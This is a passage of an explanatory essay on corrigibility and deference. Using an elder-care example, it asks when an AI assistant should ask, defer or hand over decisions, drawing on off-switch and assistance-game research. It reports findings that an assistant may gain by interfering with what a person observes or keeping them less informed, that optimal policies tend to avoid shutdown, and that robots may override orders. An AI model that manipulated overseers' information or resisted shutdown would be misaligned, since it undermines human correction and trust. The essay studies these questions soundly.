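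Freedman and Gleave fix this by adding a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the machine's work. The machine can then infer from an order to switch off that the person sees nothing else worth proposing, so it has no reason to disobey. An assistant arranging care would similarly need to distinguish "not that home" from "leave this to us".

### When each side knows something the other does not

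The person in the off-switch game knows everything that matters, but a daughter choosing between care providers she hasn't contacted rarely does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same choices but gives each side some information that the other lacks.

Their main example concerns deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has obtained some code to delete the files and has checked whether it is legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The uncertainty is about facts, and neither side is unsure that the files should go. The payoffs for running the code are:

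| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes an old computer, whereas legacy code on a new one merely fails. If nobody runs the code, the payoff is 0.

If the assistant decides alone, it runs legacy code, for an average payoff of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Modern code has an average payoff of 0 whether or not the assistant runs it, so the overall expected payoff is 1/2.

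Suppose the assistant instead always proposes running the code and waits, without saying which type it is. A person with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from approving, so they refuse. A person with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so they approve. The two versions are equally likely, so the average payoff is (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

A mixed policy does better, in which the assistant runs legacy code without asking, for an average payoff of 1, and waits for approval only when the code is modern. The person responds as before, so modern code runs only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 5/2. The overall payoff is (1 + 5/2)/2 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues report that no other policy without communication does as well. So even when the person is perfectly rational, an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person does best if it sometimes doesn't defer.

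Garber and colleagues do not calculate what a question would add in this example, but we can do so from the table. If the assistant asks "which version are you running?", it can run the code only when code and version match, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If it instead tells the person which type of code it has and leaves the decision to them, the person approves in the same cases, so the payoff is again 2.

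| Policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Assistant decides alone | 1/2 |
| Assistant always waits and says nothing about the code | 1 |
| Assistant runs legacy code and waits with modern code | 7/4 |
| Assistant asks for the version, then decides | 2 |
| Assistant reports the type of code, then the person decides | 2 |

Asking every time is worthwhile only if the burden of each question is less than 1/4, the difference between 2 and 7/4. The assistant can also ask only about legacy code, since waiting for approval already leads to the right result when the code is modern. For legacy code, asking raises the average from 1 to 3/2, so a question is worthwhile as long as its burden is less than 1/2.

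These thresholds assume that requests for approval place no burden on the person. If a request for approval instead lowers the value by c, as a question does, then asking every time yields 2 − c and the mixed policy yields 7/4 − c/2. Asking every time is then better when c is below 1/2, because the person has to respond to modern code under either policy.

### Why a question and a report can be worth the same

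The tie at 2 is an instance of a general result. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything useful that the other side knows, it can make every decision without any loss, even if it doesn't know everything relevant. The assistant can therefore always wait when the person is the better-informed side, and never needs to wait when it is better informed itself.

Now suppose each side can send the other a free message before anyone acts. If the person can pass on everything they have observed, the assistant becomes the better-informed side and can decide alone, while the person can decide every time if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. Either way, the decision draws on everything both sides know, and no policy can improve on that. A clarifying question and a handover with a report are therefore equally good when communication is free and complete.

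The equality assumes that both sides share the same payoff, reason correctly and have no difficulty passing on what they know. Real cases differ on the last assumption. Garber and colleagues require as many possible messages as there are things the sender might have observed. In the file game, each side needs only two messages. An assistant that has checked which of 20 care agencies have places free could have found any of about a million (2²⁰) combinations, while the daughter's answer about safety and independence has two possible values. She can tell the assistant her priority much more easily than it can tell her everything it found.

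The assistant should ask a clarifying question when the person can easily state what they know, and hand the decision to the person with a report when the assistant can easily state what it knows.

| | Person's knowledge is easy to say | Person's knowledge is hard to say |
|---|---|---|
| System's knowledge is easy to say | Either works, so use whichever takes less effort | Hand over with a report |
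| System's knowledge is hard to say | Ask | Neither a single question nor a report is enough |

The choice may depend on how the father copes with strangers, what he was like in hospital and which neighbour looks in, all of which the daughter would struggle to explain in an answer. If so, and the assistant has found only two prices, two starting dates and how quickly help could arrive, it should tell her these and leave the decision to her. If she has a clear priority and the assistant has compared dozens of agencies, it should ask for the priority and choose the agency itself.

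The length of a complete message overstates the difficulty in some cases, because either side can leave out what would not affect the decision. The assistant may need to report only the best agency of each kind. A question can shorten the person's message too, by showing which part of their knowledge matters. Another version of the file game from Garber and colleagues has three operating systems and two types of code:

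| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

The person would need three different messages to report the version. But an assistant that has looked at its code could ask "Is it 1.1?" for type A and "Is it 1.0?" for type B. A yes or no answer is then enough to make the right decision in every case, with an expected payoff of 5/3.

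A short exchange also lets the person and the assistant avoid a hard calculation. Garber and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies is NP-complete in general, so no known method is guaranteed to solve large games quickly. The policy that earned 7/4 required the assistant and the person to coordinate without speaking. Once either side has told the other everything relevant, the decision-maker can work out the best action in that case.

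### When only part of the knowledge gets across

Garber and colleagues show that a system does not reliably defer more as the person learns more or as the two sides communicate more. In the game with three versions, suppose the person at first knows only whether the version starts with 1 or 2. The best policy is for the assistant always to wait and for the person to approve only on version 2.0, which gives a payoff of 1. If the person can also distinguish 1.0 from 1.1, the best payoff without communication rises to 4/3, but the assistant waits only with type B code.

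The better-informed person can approve type B code on version 1.1, which is worth 3. Without knowing the code's type, though, the person would also approve type A code there, losing 2, and refuse it on version 1.0, where it is worth 1. The assistant does better to run type A code itself, because it takes the same loss on version 1.1 but also gains 1 on version 1.0. When it waits for approval instead, the person can infer that the code is type B.

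Partial reports can have the same effect. In another of their examples, the assistant sees one of three signals, two of them rare and one common, and the person sees one of four. The stakes are very high when a rare signal appears. The table shows the best policy when the assistant has one, two or three possible messages, if each rare signal has a 5% chance. (With the payoffs that Garber and colleagues print, always waiting ties with the policy in the second row. The figures here increase one small payoff by half, which breaks the tie.)

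| Possible messages | Best policy for the assistant | How often it waits | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, so it can report nothing | Wait on every signal | 100% | 7.5 |
| Two | Wait on the rare signals and say which it is, act alone on the common one | 10% | 9.9 |
| Three | Wait on every signal and say which it is | 100% | 10.4 |

With two messages, the assistant can tell the person which rare signal it has seen. If it also waited for the person when it saw the common signal, it would have to reuse one of those messages, and the person would refuse some actions that were worth taking. So with a slightly better report, the assistant makes 90% of the decisions itself, while with a complete report, the person makes them all.

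Restricting what the person can say may also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues describe a game in which the assistant waits in 40% of cases if the person can first send one of two messages, but in only 20% if the person can send none. In the cases where it no longer waits, it switches itself off because it can't tell whether the action would be a disaster. A system that defers less therefore doesn't necessarily do more on its own authority.

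More information or more messages never lower the best achievable payoff in these games, but Garber and colleagues argue that how often the system defers still matters because the payoff may not capture everything the person wants. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi responds by ranking deference strictly above success at the task, with truthfulness as a separate requirement, and proves that this secures deference in a single round of the partially observable game. In the file deletion game, an assistant that always waited would give up 3/4 of a unit of payoff if it stayed silent, but nothing if it also reported the type of code, which is a good argument for pairing deference with a report.

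The report helps only if the person uses it well. Garber and colleagues consider a person who ignores what a request for approval implies about the assistant's information. In one game, such a person refuses a good proposal because it looks bad on average, without realising that the assistant would make it only when it was good. The payoff is 1/3. A person with less information cannot recognise that situation and approves the proposal, which raises the payoff to 1/2. An assistant could therefore have a reason to keep someone less informed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) also shows that an assistant can gain by interfering with what a person observes when the person's choices are partly random. A handover with a report needs a check that the report is complete, even if the assistant's goal is to help.

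People can also convey what they know through their actions, if the system interprets those actions properly. In a block-building task from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a robot is unsure which of two shapes a person wants. At one point, someone who wants shape A has to place a block at the side, while someone who wants shape B can place it at the side or on top. A robot that treats the person as working alone assumes that a person who wants shape A is twice as likely to place the block at the side as one who wants shape B. If its initial belief in shape A was 25%, seeing the block placed at the side raises it to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%, so the robot completes shape B. Placing the block on top would also point to shape B, so no move by the person can correct the robot when its initial belief in shape A is below one third.

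A robot that expects the person to choose moves as signals infers that a block placed at the side means shape A, because someone who wanted shape B could have made that clear by placing the block on top. This works if people do choose their moves that way. When the person can speak, asking which shape they want is simpler and depends less on such assumptions.

### What attention costs, and when to ask

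The off-switch theorem assumes that getting a person's approval takes no time or effort. Freedman and Gleave object that it will usually take a lot of both, because the person has to read the proposal and think about it while the machine waits. They imagine a household robot that asks whether to switch itself off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. The robot would probably never do anything unwelcome, but nobody would keep one that asked so often.

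The attention each request takes affects which proposals the assistant should submit for approval. Waiting improved the expected result of the reservation by 1.8 when the assistant was 70% sure and by 0.3 when it was 95% sure. If each request reduces the payoff by 0.5, the assistant should wait in the first case and act in the second, even if the family never makes mistakes. In the second case, it will sometimes reserve a room that the family would have refused. An assistant could save attention by asking for approval of a whole plan at once, but Freedman and Gleave point out that long plans are harder to judge, so the person will make more mistakes. Breaking the plan into simple steps makes each judgement more reliable but requires more requests.

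Such a machine acts without asking but stops when told to, so whether it still counts as open to correction is partly a matter of definition. In a comment on the post, Gleave prefers an assistant that asks only when it is truly uncertain, as long as it estimates its uncertainty accurately. That condition is hard to meet, given how often the language models in the escalation experiments overestimated their own accuracy. The objection supports asking less often and at better moments rather than handing over, because a full handover usually takes more of the person's time than a question.

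Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) argue in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* that assistance games let a system act while it is still learning what people want. In reward learning, the system learns this first and then acts. In an assistance game, as Garber and colleagues summarise the argument, one policy covers both learning and acting. The system can therefore start on work that is useful whatever the person wants, and postpone a question until the answer would affect its next step. It never has to ask the questions that don't become relevant.

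Suppose the daughter's priority matters only if the residential home will accept her father, and there is a 30% chance that it won't. If the assistant asks her straight away, the question always lowers the payoff by 1. If it rings the home first, it needs to ask her only 70% of the time, which raises the average payoff by 0.3. It can also book a medical assessment in the meantime, since either arrangement would need one.

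If the assistant postpones the question, someone else might take the last room while it prepares. This matters only if the home would have accepted the father (70%) and the daughter puts safety first (40%, as in the earlier calculation), in which case the family loses 10. A 5% chance of losing the room reduces the expected payoff by 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.14, so postponing is still worthwhile. If the chance is above about 11%, the assistant should ask at once.

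*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) models a stricter case, in which a machine learns the true objective at a fixed time and can learn nothing about it before then. Until that time, it has to act so that it can still do well under whichever objective turns out to be right. For the care assistant, this favours a cancellable room booking over a binding contract.

Shah's argument is about when a machine should ask questions, not whether it will accept being switched off. In a comment on Freedman and Gleave's post, Shah says the best policies in both assistance games and reward learning would tend to avoid shutdown.

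Assistance games have been difficult to solve on a realistic scale. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer, in small grid worlds with goals such as lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) provide the first provably efficient learning methods for repeated games in which the assistant sees only what the person does. They compare the assistant's results with those of the best joint policies in hindsight, and their model lets the person's preferences change from round to round. The assistant cannot ask questions in this setting, so it has to learn from a series of actions what a person might have told it in a sentence.

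## What happens when the question leaves out what matters

In the assistance games described so far, the possibilities the machine considers always include what the person wants. A real assistant's model of the person may leave out or misdescribe something that matters, which researchers call misspecification. Suppose the care assistant has listed two arrangements and two priorities, but the family most wants the father to live with relatives, which would mean moving in with his son. The assistant writes its question from its own list, so it asks the daughter whether independence or safety comes first. She says independence because she cannot picture him in an institution, and the assistant books the visiting carers.

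She answered honestly, but her answer made the assistant more confident in a wrong choice. If the assistant treats such answers as 80% reliable, its probability that independence comes first rises from 60% to 86% after hers. A second answer of the same kind would raise it to 96%, and a third question would not be worth asking.

Adding "something I haven't listed" as a third possibility hardly helps if the question still offers only two answers. Suppose the assistant gives this possibility 10% and splits the rest between independence and safety as before. If a daughter who wants something else is equally likely to give either answer, hearing "independence" lowers that probability only to 9%. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. A robot that tracks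 its uncertainty still works out only which of its hypotheses is right, never whether any of them is.

### When obeying beats inferring

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out how such gaps affect a robot that receives orders. In their model, a person orders an action at every step, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. An action's payoff is a weighted sum of its features, such as how safe it is. The person knows the weights but sometimes gives a poor order, and makes serious mistakes less often than small ones.

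One kind of robot always obeys, so every decision is a full handover to the person. Another treats each order as evidence about the weights, much as an assistant treats the answer to a clarifying question, and then takes whichever action looks best. The difference between them is the autonomy advantage, the extra payoff from the robot's own choice compared with following the order:

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

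If the robot's model of the person is right, the best policy never has a negative advantage over always obeying. The robot can always choose to obey, so it departs from an order only when its evidence as a whole points to a better action. The advantage is zero only if the person never makes mistakes.

Suppose the daughter chooses between two carers every week and picks the one who suits her father 80% of the time. If the right carer is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, an obedient assistant averages 8. An assistant that has learned from many weeks of her choices what suits him can average 10, but it overrules her one week in five. Milli and colleagues show that this trade-off is unavoidable, because a robot can do better than a person's orders only by sometimes disobeying them. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains, but it also learns more slowly.

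All this depends on the robot having the right features. The table gives invented scores for three care arrangements.

| | Safety | Independence | Time with family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential home | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Visiting carers | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Son's house | 6 | 5 | 10 |

An assistant without the last column can never rate the son's house best, as long as it assumes that the family doesn't dislike safety or independence. The son's house comes closest when the two matter equally, but even then it scores 5.5 and the other arrangements score 6. If the daughter orders the assistant to arrange the move to her brother's house, the assistant treats her order as a mistake and books something else. With the last column and equal weights, the son's house scores highest by a wide margin.

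The simulations showed the same pattern. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they would have with the right model, and their autonomy advantage could turn negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but eventually reached the full advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. Their long-term aim is robots that judge when to obey, but they want current robots to err on the side of obedience.

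### Noticing that something is missing

Milli and colleagues also devised a test for missing features. It applies to a robot that estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the person's orders most probable.

1. For an initial period, 10 orders in the simulations, the robot obeys every order.
2. For each of these orders, it works out what it would have done if that had been the only order it had ever received.
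3. If the result matches the order almost every time, the robot starts acting on its own estimates. Otherwise it goes on obeying.

The test works because such a robot can justify almost any single order by choosing suitable weights. The exception is an order for an action that no weights would make best, which should be rare if the list of features is complete. In the simulations, the test improved the performance of robots with missing features and did not change the performance of robots with the right features.

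The test needs a series of orders, though, and a family might choose a care arrangement only once. It also needs a person who is free to order anything. If the assistant asks the daughter "independence or safety?", some weighting of the two would explain either answer, so her answers would pass the test no matter how much the assistant had left out.

Bobu and colleagues use physical corrections to detect when a robot's model of human preferences leaves something out. In their example, a person pushes a robot's arm down to keep a cup near the table, but the robot has no feature for height above the table. The robot estimates both the person's preferences and how closely the person's behaviour fits any preferences it can represent. If the fit is poor under every hypothesis, the model is probably too narrow, and the robot learns less from the push. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification*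 extends a 2018 conference paper, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, in which this approach significantly reduced what the robot learned by mistake. The approach did not identify the missing feature, but an assistant could still treat a poor fit as a reason to hand over the decision.

This check would miss some omissions. A person may want something the robot cannot represent but still act in a way that its hypotheses explain fairly well, so the robot attributes the difference to clumsiness. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often with richer models. This complicates the advice to add features, because adding them leaves fewer gaps but makes the remaining ones harder to notice.

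A system can also be wrong about which options the person had in mind. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who notices only an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper bag infers a taste for flashy packaging. Likewise, a daughter who has never heard of evening carers might ask for a residential home, and the assistant would wrongly conclude that she puts safety first.

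They measured the damage in simulations on small grids. The average loss from the mistaken assumption was highest, at 2.06, when the person and the robot each considered options that the other did not, and only the robot considered the best option. The loss averaged 0.23 when the robot's list included all the person's options. In the worst cases, the person had chosen the least bad of several poor options. The robot compared that choice with better ones and inferred that the person liked what was bad about it.

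Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot fall back on a safe policy if a person chooses something it had treated as impossible. For the care assistant, that could mean signing nothing and handing the decision to the family. A question with only two options weakens this safeguard because the assistant already treats both as possible. To trigger the safeguard, the daughter would have to reject both and say, "Neither, he should live with my brother."

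### How much risk of an omission justifies a handover

In the earlier calculation, asking and then acting had a payoff of 9. Let m be the probability that the family wants something the assistant never listed. In that case, the assistant asks its question, books one of its two arrangements and does harm worth 20, perhaps because it has signed a year's contract for care that nobody wanted. After subtracting 1 for the question, the payoff is −21. The expected payoff of asking is therefore

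9(1 − m) − 21m = 9 − 30m

A full handover takes more of the family's time, so it reduces the payoff by 3. But the family knows about the son and can choose the right arrangement, worth 10, whether or not the assistant has listed it. If the family errs with probability e, and an error loses the 10, the handover has an expected payoff of 7 − 10e. The two are equal when

m = (2 + 10e) / 30

If the family never errs, the assistant should hand over the decision when the chance of an omission is above 6.7%. The threshold rises to 10% if the family errs 10% of the time.

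These thresholds are low because the calculation treats a mistake by the assistant as much more harmful than one by the family. If booking the wrong arrangement earned nothing, as a family error does, asking would be worth 9 − 10m, and the thresholds would rise to 20% and 30%.

The assistant could also add an open question, such as "Is there anything else?" If this reveals the omission half the time, and the assistant then books what the family wants, the expected payoff becomes 9 − 15m. The threshold for a family that never errs doubles to 13.3%.

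| Chance of an omission | Two-way question only | With an open question | Handover, family never errs | Handover, family errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 5% | 7.5 | 8.25 | 7 | 6 |
| 10% | 6 | 7.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 20% | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

The table assumes that asking the open question does not reduce the payoff. If asking it reduces the payoff by a further 0.5, the question is still worth adding when the chance of an omission is above 3.3%.

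The assistant will find m hard to estimate. Its probabilities for the listed options add up to 1 even when the list is incomplete, so it can't use them to tell what is missing. A record of earlier cases would be more useful, such as how often other families wanted an arrangement the assistant had not listed.

### What open questions bring out

When a survey question lists possible answers, people may not mention what matters most to them if it isn't on the list. A poll after the 2008 US presidential election asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Some could choose from a list of five issues or name another, while others answered in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that 43% of those answering in their own words named an issue that was not among the five, compared with only 8% of those who heard the list.

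The list may have reminded people of things they cared about, and it did not necessarily distort all the other answers. 58% of voters chose the economy when they heard it as an option, but only 35% named it unprompted. An open question can therefore miss what a list would have caught, so an assistant has reason to use both.

The system should probably ask the open question first. Pew Research Center generally puts open questions near the beginning of a survey, because people who have just answered closed questions on a topic are much more likely to mention the ideas those questions raised. If the daughter has just compared independence with safety, she may answer "Is there anything else?" by saying more about independence and safety.

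The wording of a question matters too. In American primary care, asking patients whether there was "something else" they wanted to discuss removed most unmet concerns, while asking about "anything else" left about as many as not asking. *How patients understand physicians’ solicitations of additional concerns* (Robinson and Heritage, 2016), which used videos of 144 visits, found that requests for further concerns can also bias patients against mentioning problems that a doctor has already diagnosed. The daughter might similarly leave out how close her father is to his son, because it isn't news.

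The assumption that an open question reveals half of all omissions may therefore be optimistic, especially if the question asks about "anything else". The assistant also cannot rely on later objections to reveal the missing facts, since people in the Ask2Decide experiment often rejected a plan without giving the fact needed to correct it. The survey and medical findings show how people respond to questions, but they concern voters' opinions and patients' health problems, so they do not give a value of m for care decisions.

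### Aiming the question better

Some questions leave out what matters because the system has learned badly about something it could have asked about, and better questions can fix this. For example, a person might teach a robot to carry coffee by guiding its arm. If the cup stays upright every time but passes a laptop at very different distances, either the person doesn't care about the laptop or they couldn't attend to everything at once. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use this variation to find features that the person may have taught poorly. For each feature, the robot compares the variation with what it would expect if the person were paying attention to that feature and if they weren't.

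Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the diagnosis to choose questions.

1. The robot keeps what it has learned about the features that the person taught well.
2. It discards what it has learned about the poorly taught features, because the demonstrations may have been misleading.
3. It assumes that features have almost no weight if a language model judges them irrelevant to the task.
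4. It shows the person two movements, chosen for their expected information gain, and the person picks one. Since most of the remaining uncertainty is about the poorly taught features, the two movements tend to differ in those. The robot can also name these features and ask the person to focus on them.

In simulations, the researchers scored the movements each robot rated highest after a given number of questions. Without the added explanations, the new method outperformed a standard method that trusted the demonstrations, by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions.

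Twelve people then answered questions about a simulated robot carrying coffee. Correcting the robot's starting beliefs and naming the uncertain feature each improved what it learned, and doing both worked best. People found the questions easier when the robot named the feature, rating their workload at about 17 out of 100 on average, compared with 25 when it didn't.

These gains are useful, but the study did not test whether the robot could discover a missing feature. The researchers told the participants all four objectives at the start, gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features, and allowed only two answers, "Prefer A" and "Prefer B". The robot was uncertain about how much weight to give known preferences for its movements. In the care calculation, a method like this would make asking more valuable when what the family wants is on the list, but it would leave m unchanged.

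The step that removes irrelevant features could even increase m. The language model is instructed to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly lead to a clearly bad result, and to drop it when in doubt. This saves people from pointless questions, but it could also remove an unusual concern. If the father would be miserable without his dog, an assistant built this way might have considered the dog and removed it from the list before asking the daughter anything.

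Naming one feature can also draw attention away from the rest. In Merker and colleagues' study of demonstrations, 12 people guided a real robot arm. When the robot said it was uncertain about its distance from a person, their demonstrations varied about 3.4 times as much in distance from the laptop as when it gave no guidance. The phrase "distance to the laptop" was also ambiguous, because some participants took it as a request to show a safe working distance and others as a request to stay as far away as possible.

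The simulations with paired movements had a related problem. When only one feature was in doubt, naming it helped at first, but the results later got worse because the answers did not show how to balance that feature against the others. The simulated people considered only the features the robot named, which real people probably would not do. Still, one participant in the user study preferred to balance the features without being told which to focus on, and Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the focus as the robot learns. If the assistant tells the daughter to concentrate on independence, she may be less likely to mention her brother.

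### Options that nobody has considered

The family in these calculations knew about the option the assistant had missed. There may be another option that neither has considered, such as a flat for the father in a building with staff on call.

A comparison can sometimes introduce a new option. Merker and colleagues' robot chooses from thousands of generated movements, and a person may prefer one they had never imagined. But the robot can judge these movements only by features it already has. A care assistant that searched widely could likewise find the flat and recognise that it offers both safety and independence, but the search would not reveal that the dog matters.

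Handing over the decision helps only if the family thinks of the missing option. Let k be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise the family picks a wrong arrangement and suffers the same harm of 20. If the family makes no other errors, the handover is worth

7 − 30m(1 − k)

The handover is better than asking the two-way question only when m × k is above 6.7%. If the family would think of half the missing options, the chance of an omission must be above 13.3% for the handover to be better. If the family would think of none, the handover is always worse by 2, because the family spends more time and makes the same mistake.

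The experiments here do not give a value for k. Merker and colleagues did not hand anyone a whole decision, and Milli and colleagues simulated people who already knew what they wanted. A family does have some ways to find new options. It can visit a residential home, dislike it and keep looking, or talk to a social worker.

A handover with a report may make the family less likely to look for other options. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* describes how doctors who list treatment options can constrain a patient's choice by showing a preference or ruling options out. A report that covers only the residential home and visiting carers could constrain the family's choice too. Pollsters know that earlier questions can affect the answers to later ones, so the assistant should probably ask what the family has in mind before showing its own list.

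The missing consideration may also be moral. If neither the assistant nor the relatives think about whether the father agrees to move, handing the decision to the relatives will not correct the omission.

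## Decisions a person should make even when one answer would suffice

Suppose the assistant's list leaves nothing out, the daughter answers truthfully, and her answer is enough to identify the best arrangement. By the earlier figures, asking is worth 9 and a full handover 7, so the assistant should ask. Two arguments for handing over still apply, because neither depends on who would choose better. The choice may belong to a particular person, and someone may have to be accountable for the result.

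### Whose choice it is

Suppose a neighbour knows a man well enough to predict all his choices. While the man is in hospital, the neighbour gives up the lease on the man's house and moves his things to a flat the man would have picked himself. The neighbour guessed correctly but still wronged him, because the decision was the man's to make. Asking him beforehand whether he would prefer a garden or a lift would not have changed that.

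But people often delegate decisions. If the daughter meant the assistant to choose the arrangement as well as book it, the assistant is using authority she gave it when it asks one question and signs a contract. The argument therefore supports a handover only for decisions that the person did not delegate. "Arrange good care" surely covers picking an agency and setting the visiting hours, but probably not moving her father out of his house. The daughter also can't delegate a choice that isn't hers. If her father still understands what is at stake, the choice is his, and handing it to her would be a mistake too.

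A designer could try to account for this by adding a value v to the payoff whenever the right person decides. The handover is then worth 7 + v, which beats asking if v is above 2. But suppose v is 3 and the family has a busy week, so that deciding reduces the payoff by 6 instead of 3. The handover is now worth 7 and asking is still worth 9, so the assistant takes the decision back. Someone who thinks the father has a right to choose would object that he keeps that right even when using it is inconvenient. They would want the designer to forbid the assistant from deciding for him, whatever the calculation shows, much as Nayebi ranks deference strictly above success at the task.

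### What makes someone answerable

The debate about who must answer for a machine's decisions has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control" over these weapons without settling what the phrase meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

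They first explain why having a person "in the loop" isn't enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on takes part in the process, but may have too little information or too few options to control it.

Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. We can test this by asking what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but someone noticed that it was relying on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. Similarly, an assistant that books a place in a residential home whenever a message mentions a fall might satisfy many families. A designer should test it with messages that still mention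 a fall but come from families who care about different things.

Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone means well, but no one meets both parts of the condition. The same could happen with the father's care. The assistant's developers know that it never checks whether he agrees to a move, but they assume the family will. The daughter knows she will have to face her father and brother, but she thinks the assistant has checked.

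| Condition | Clarifying question | Full handover |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Met for the reasons the question covers, if the system uses the answer properly | Met for any reason the person acts on, if they have the relevant facts |
| Tracing | Met if the person knows how the system will use the answer and that they will answer for the result | Met if the person understands the system's part in the decision and that they will answer for the result |

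A handover covers more reasons. It also makes tracing easier, because the daughter at least knows she is making a decision. If the assistant only asks whether independence or safety comes first, she may not realise that her answer will lead to a signed contract.

But the two conditions do not require a person to make the final choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept in principle that a commander could keep control of a weapon without approving each attack, by deploying it only where it will behave as intended, though they doubt that current training and procedures achieve this. They also argue that pilots, who normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, should check before the flight, or have others check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make such checks possible. Similarly, a clarifying question can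 meet both conditions if the daughter knows what the assistant will do with her answer and accepts that she is answerable for it. Responsibility is therefore a reason for a handover only when a short explanation would not give her that understanding.

Meeting both conditions doesn't make a decision right, either. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets them, and so might relatives who lock the father in, knowing exactly what they are doing. The conditions also don't determine whose reasons are relevant, so a designer still has to work out whether the choice belongs to the father or the daughter.

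What goes wrong when nobody is answerable? The term "responsibility gap" first referred to the difficulty of blaming anyone for harm done by machines that learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four problems:

- **Culpability:** nobody can fairly take the blame.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved cannot explain to one another why they acted as they did.
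- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation from the officials who made a decision about them.
- **Active responsibility:** the people involved are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm in the first place.

A handover helps most with the second problem. If the father asks why he is moving, a daughter who weighed the choice can give him her reasons, while one who only answered a question may have to say that she told the assistant to put safety first and it did the rest. A handover can also make the first problem harder to see, because her name is on the contract whether or not she understood it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible without giving them real control can be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

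### Taking someone's word about what is right

The daughter's answer may also be evidence about what is right, and philosophers disagree about how much people should rely on such evidence. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, imagines someone wondering whether it is wrong to eat meat. Nobody objects if this person trusts a friend about whether animals can suffer, or listens to the friend's arguments and assesses them. But many people find it odd to simply accept the friend's verdict that eating meat is wrong. Hills calls a verdict without reasons "pure moral testimony".

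McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, uses the oddity of deferring to others on moral questions to challenge moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts to discover. If some of these facts are hard to see, some people should be better than others at finding them, and deferring to those people should be no stranger than deferring to a geographer.

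Hills argues that being told an act is wrong does not give a person an understanding of why it is wrong. Someone who understands why can follow an explanation, put it in their own words, get from the reasons to the verdict, and do the same in a similar case. These abilities take practice, and people can seldom pass them on by stating a conclusion. On Hills's view, a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone said it was right acts rightly, but the act lacks moral worth because the shopkeeper isn't responding to the reasons that make it right. She accepts, though, that people with poor moral judgement may do better to find someone reliable and defer to them.

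*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that relying on others for moral beliefs is no worse than relying on them for other beliefs. In one example, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money. They would benefit if it were fair, so they don't trust their own judgement and ask a friend. If they kept thinking about it alone, they might only talk themselves into it. A friend may also be more practised at noticing unfairness, just as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

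Sliwa argues that other cases seem odd for reasons other than deference. A man who phones a friend to ask whether saving a drowning child is worth a ruined suit is alarming because he doesn't already know. Relying on a friend's verdict about eating meat seems odd because thoughtful people disagree about it, so one friend's opinion is weak evidence, just as one expert's opinion would be about a disputed Monet. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a related explanation, that deferring on moral questions seems suspicious because it resembles deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself.

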